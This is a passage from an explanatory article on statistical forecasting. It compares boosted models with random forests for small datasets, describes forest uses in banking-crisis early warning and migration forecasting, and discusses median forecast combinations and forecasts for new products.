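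Training across series gave the boosted models tens of millions of rows. If one product's price fell just before a holiday, the data contained many similar cases from other products and stores. A shop with 12 products and five years of monthly sales has only 720 rows, even before creating lags reduces that number, and they all come from the same 60 months. Its data cover five Decembers and may include no price cuts for some products.

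Choosing when to stop boosting is also harder for the shop. Holding back a month of sales does little harm when there are millions of rows, but with only 720, the held-back data may be too noisy to show when the model starts to overfit.

### Who uses forests, and for what

Economists who advise central banks often use random forests for early warning of crises. Bluwstein and colleagues mention two earlier examples. Alessi and Detken used forests to predict banking crises in EU countries, and Joy and colleagues applied them to banking and currency crises in 36 advanced economies. A regulator with limited staff may care more about which countries to examine first than about the exact probability of a crisis, and forests rank countries well even when their probabilities are slightly off.

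Migration forecasters use random forests because there are hundreds of possible predictors and no agreed theory of which ones matter, and a forest can use them all without a separate selection step. The asylum study still combined its forest with a boosted model.

Businesses can also combine a forest with other models. In the semiconductor test, the median forecast of all eight models had a percentage error close to that of the best classical methods, even though it included the forest and two methods that did much worse. The median limits the influence of any one bad forecast and needs no estimated weights. These results do not show whether the forest improved the combination. To find out, a company would have to compare the median with and without the forest on past quarters.

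The right choice also depends on which errors matter most. Pick and Timmermann point out that one forecaster may want the lowest average error across all units, while another wants to avoid a very poor forecast for any single unit. In two applications they describe, only combinations of pooled and separate regressions were never the worst forecast for any unit. A company that would lose a major customer if it ran out of one product might prefer a combination, even if another method had a slightly lower average error.

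A separate autoregression or smoothing model can't be fitted to a new product with no sales history. Pick and Timmermann suggest grouping existing series and averaging the forecasts from the groups that the new one resembles. A forest trained on all of a company's products can do something similar if its predictors describe the product, such as its price and type, instead of its past sales. The forecast is then a weighted average of comparable products' sales, so its accuracy depends on how closely those products resemble the new one.
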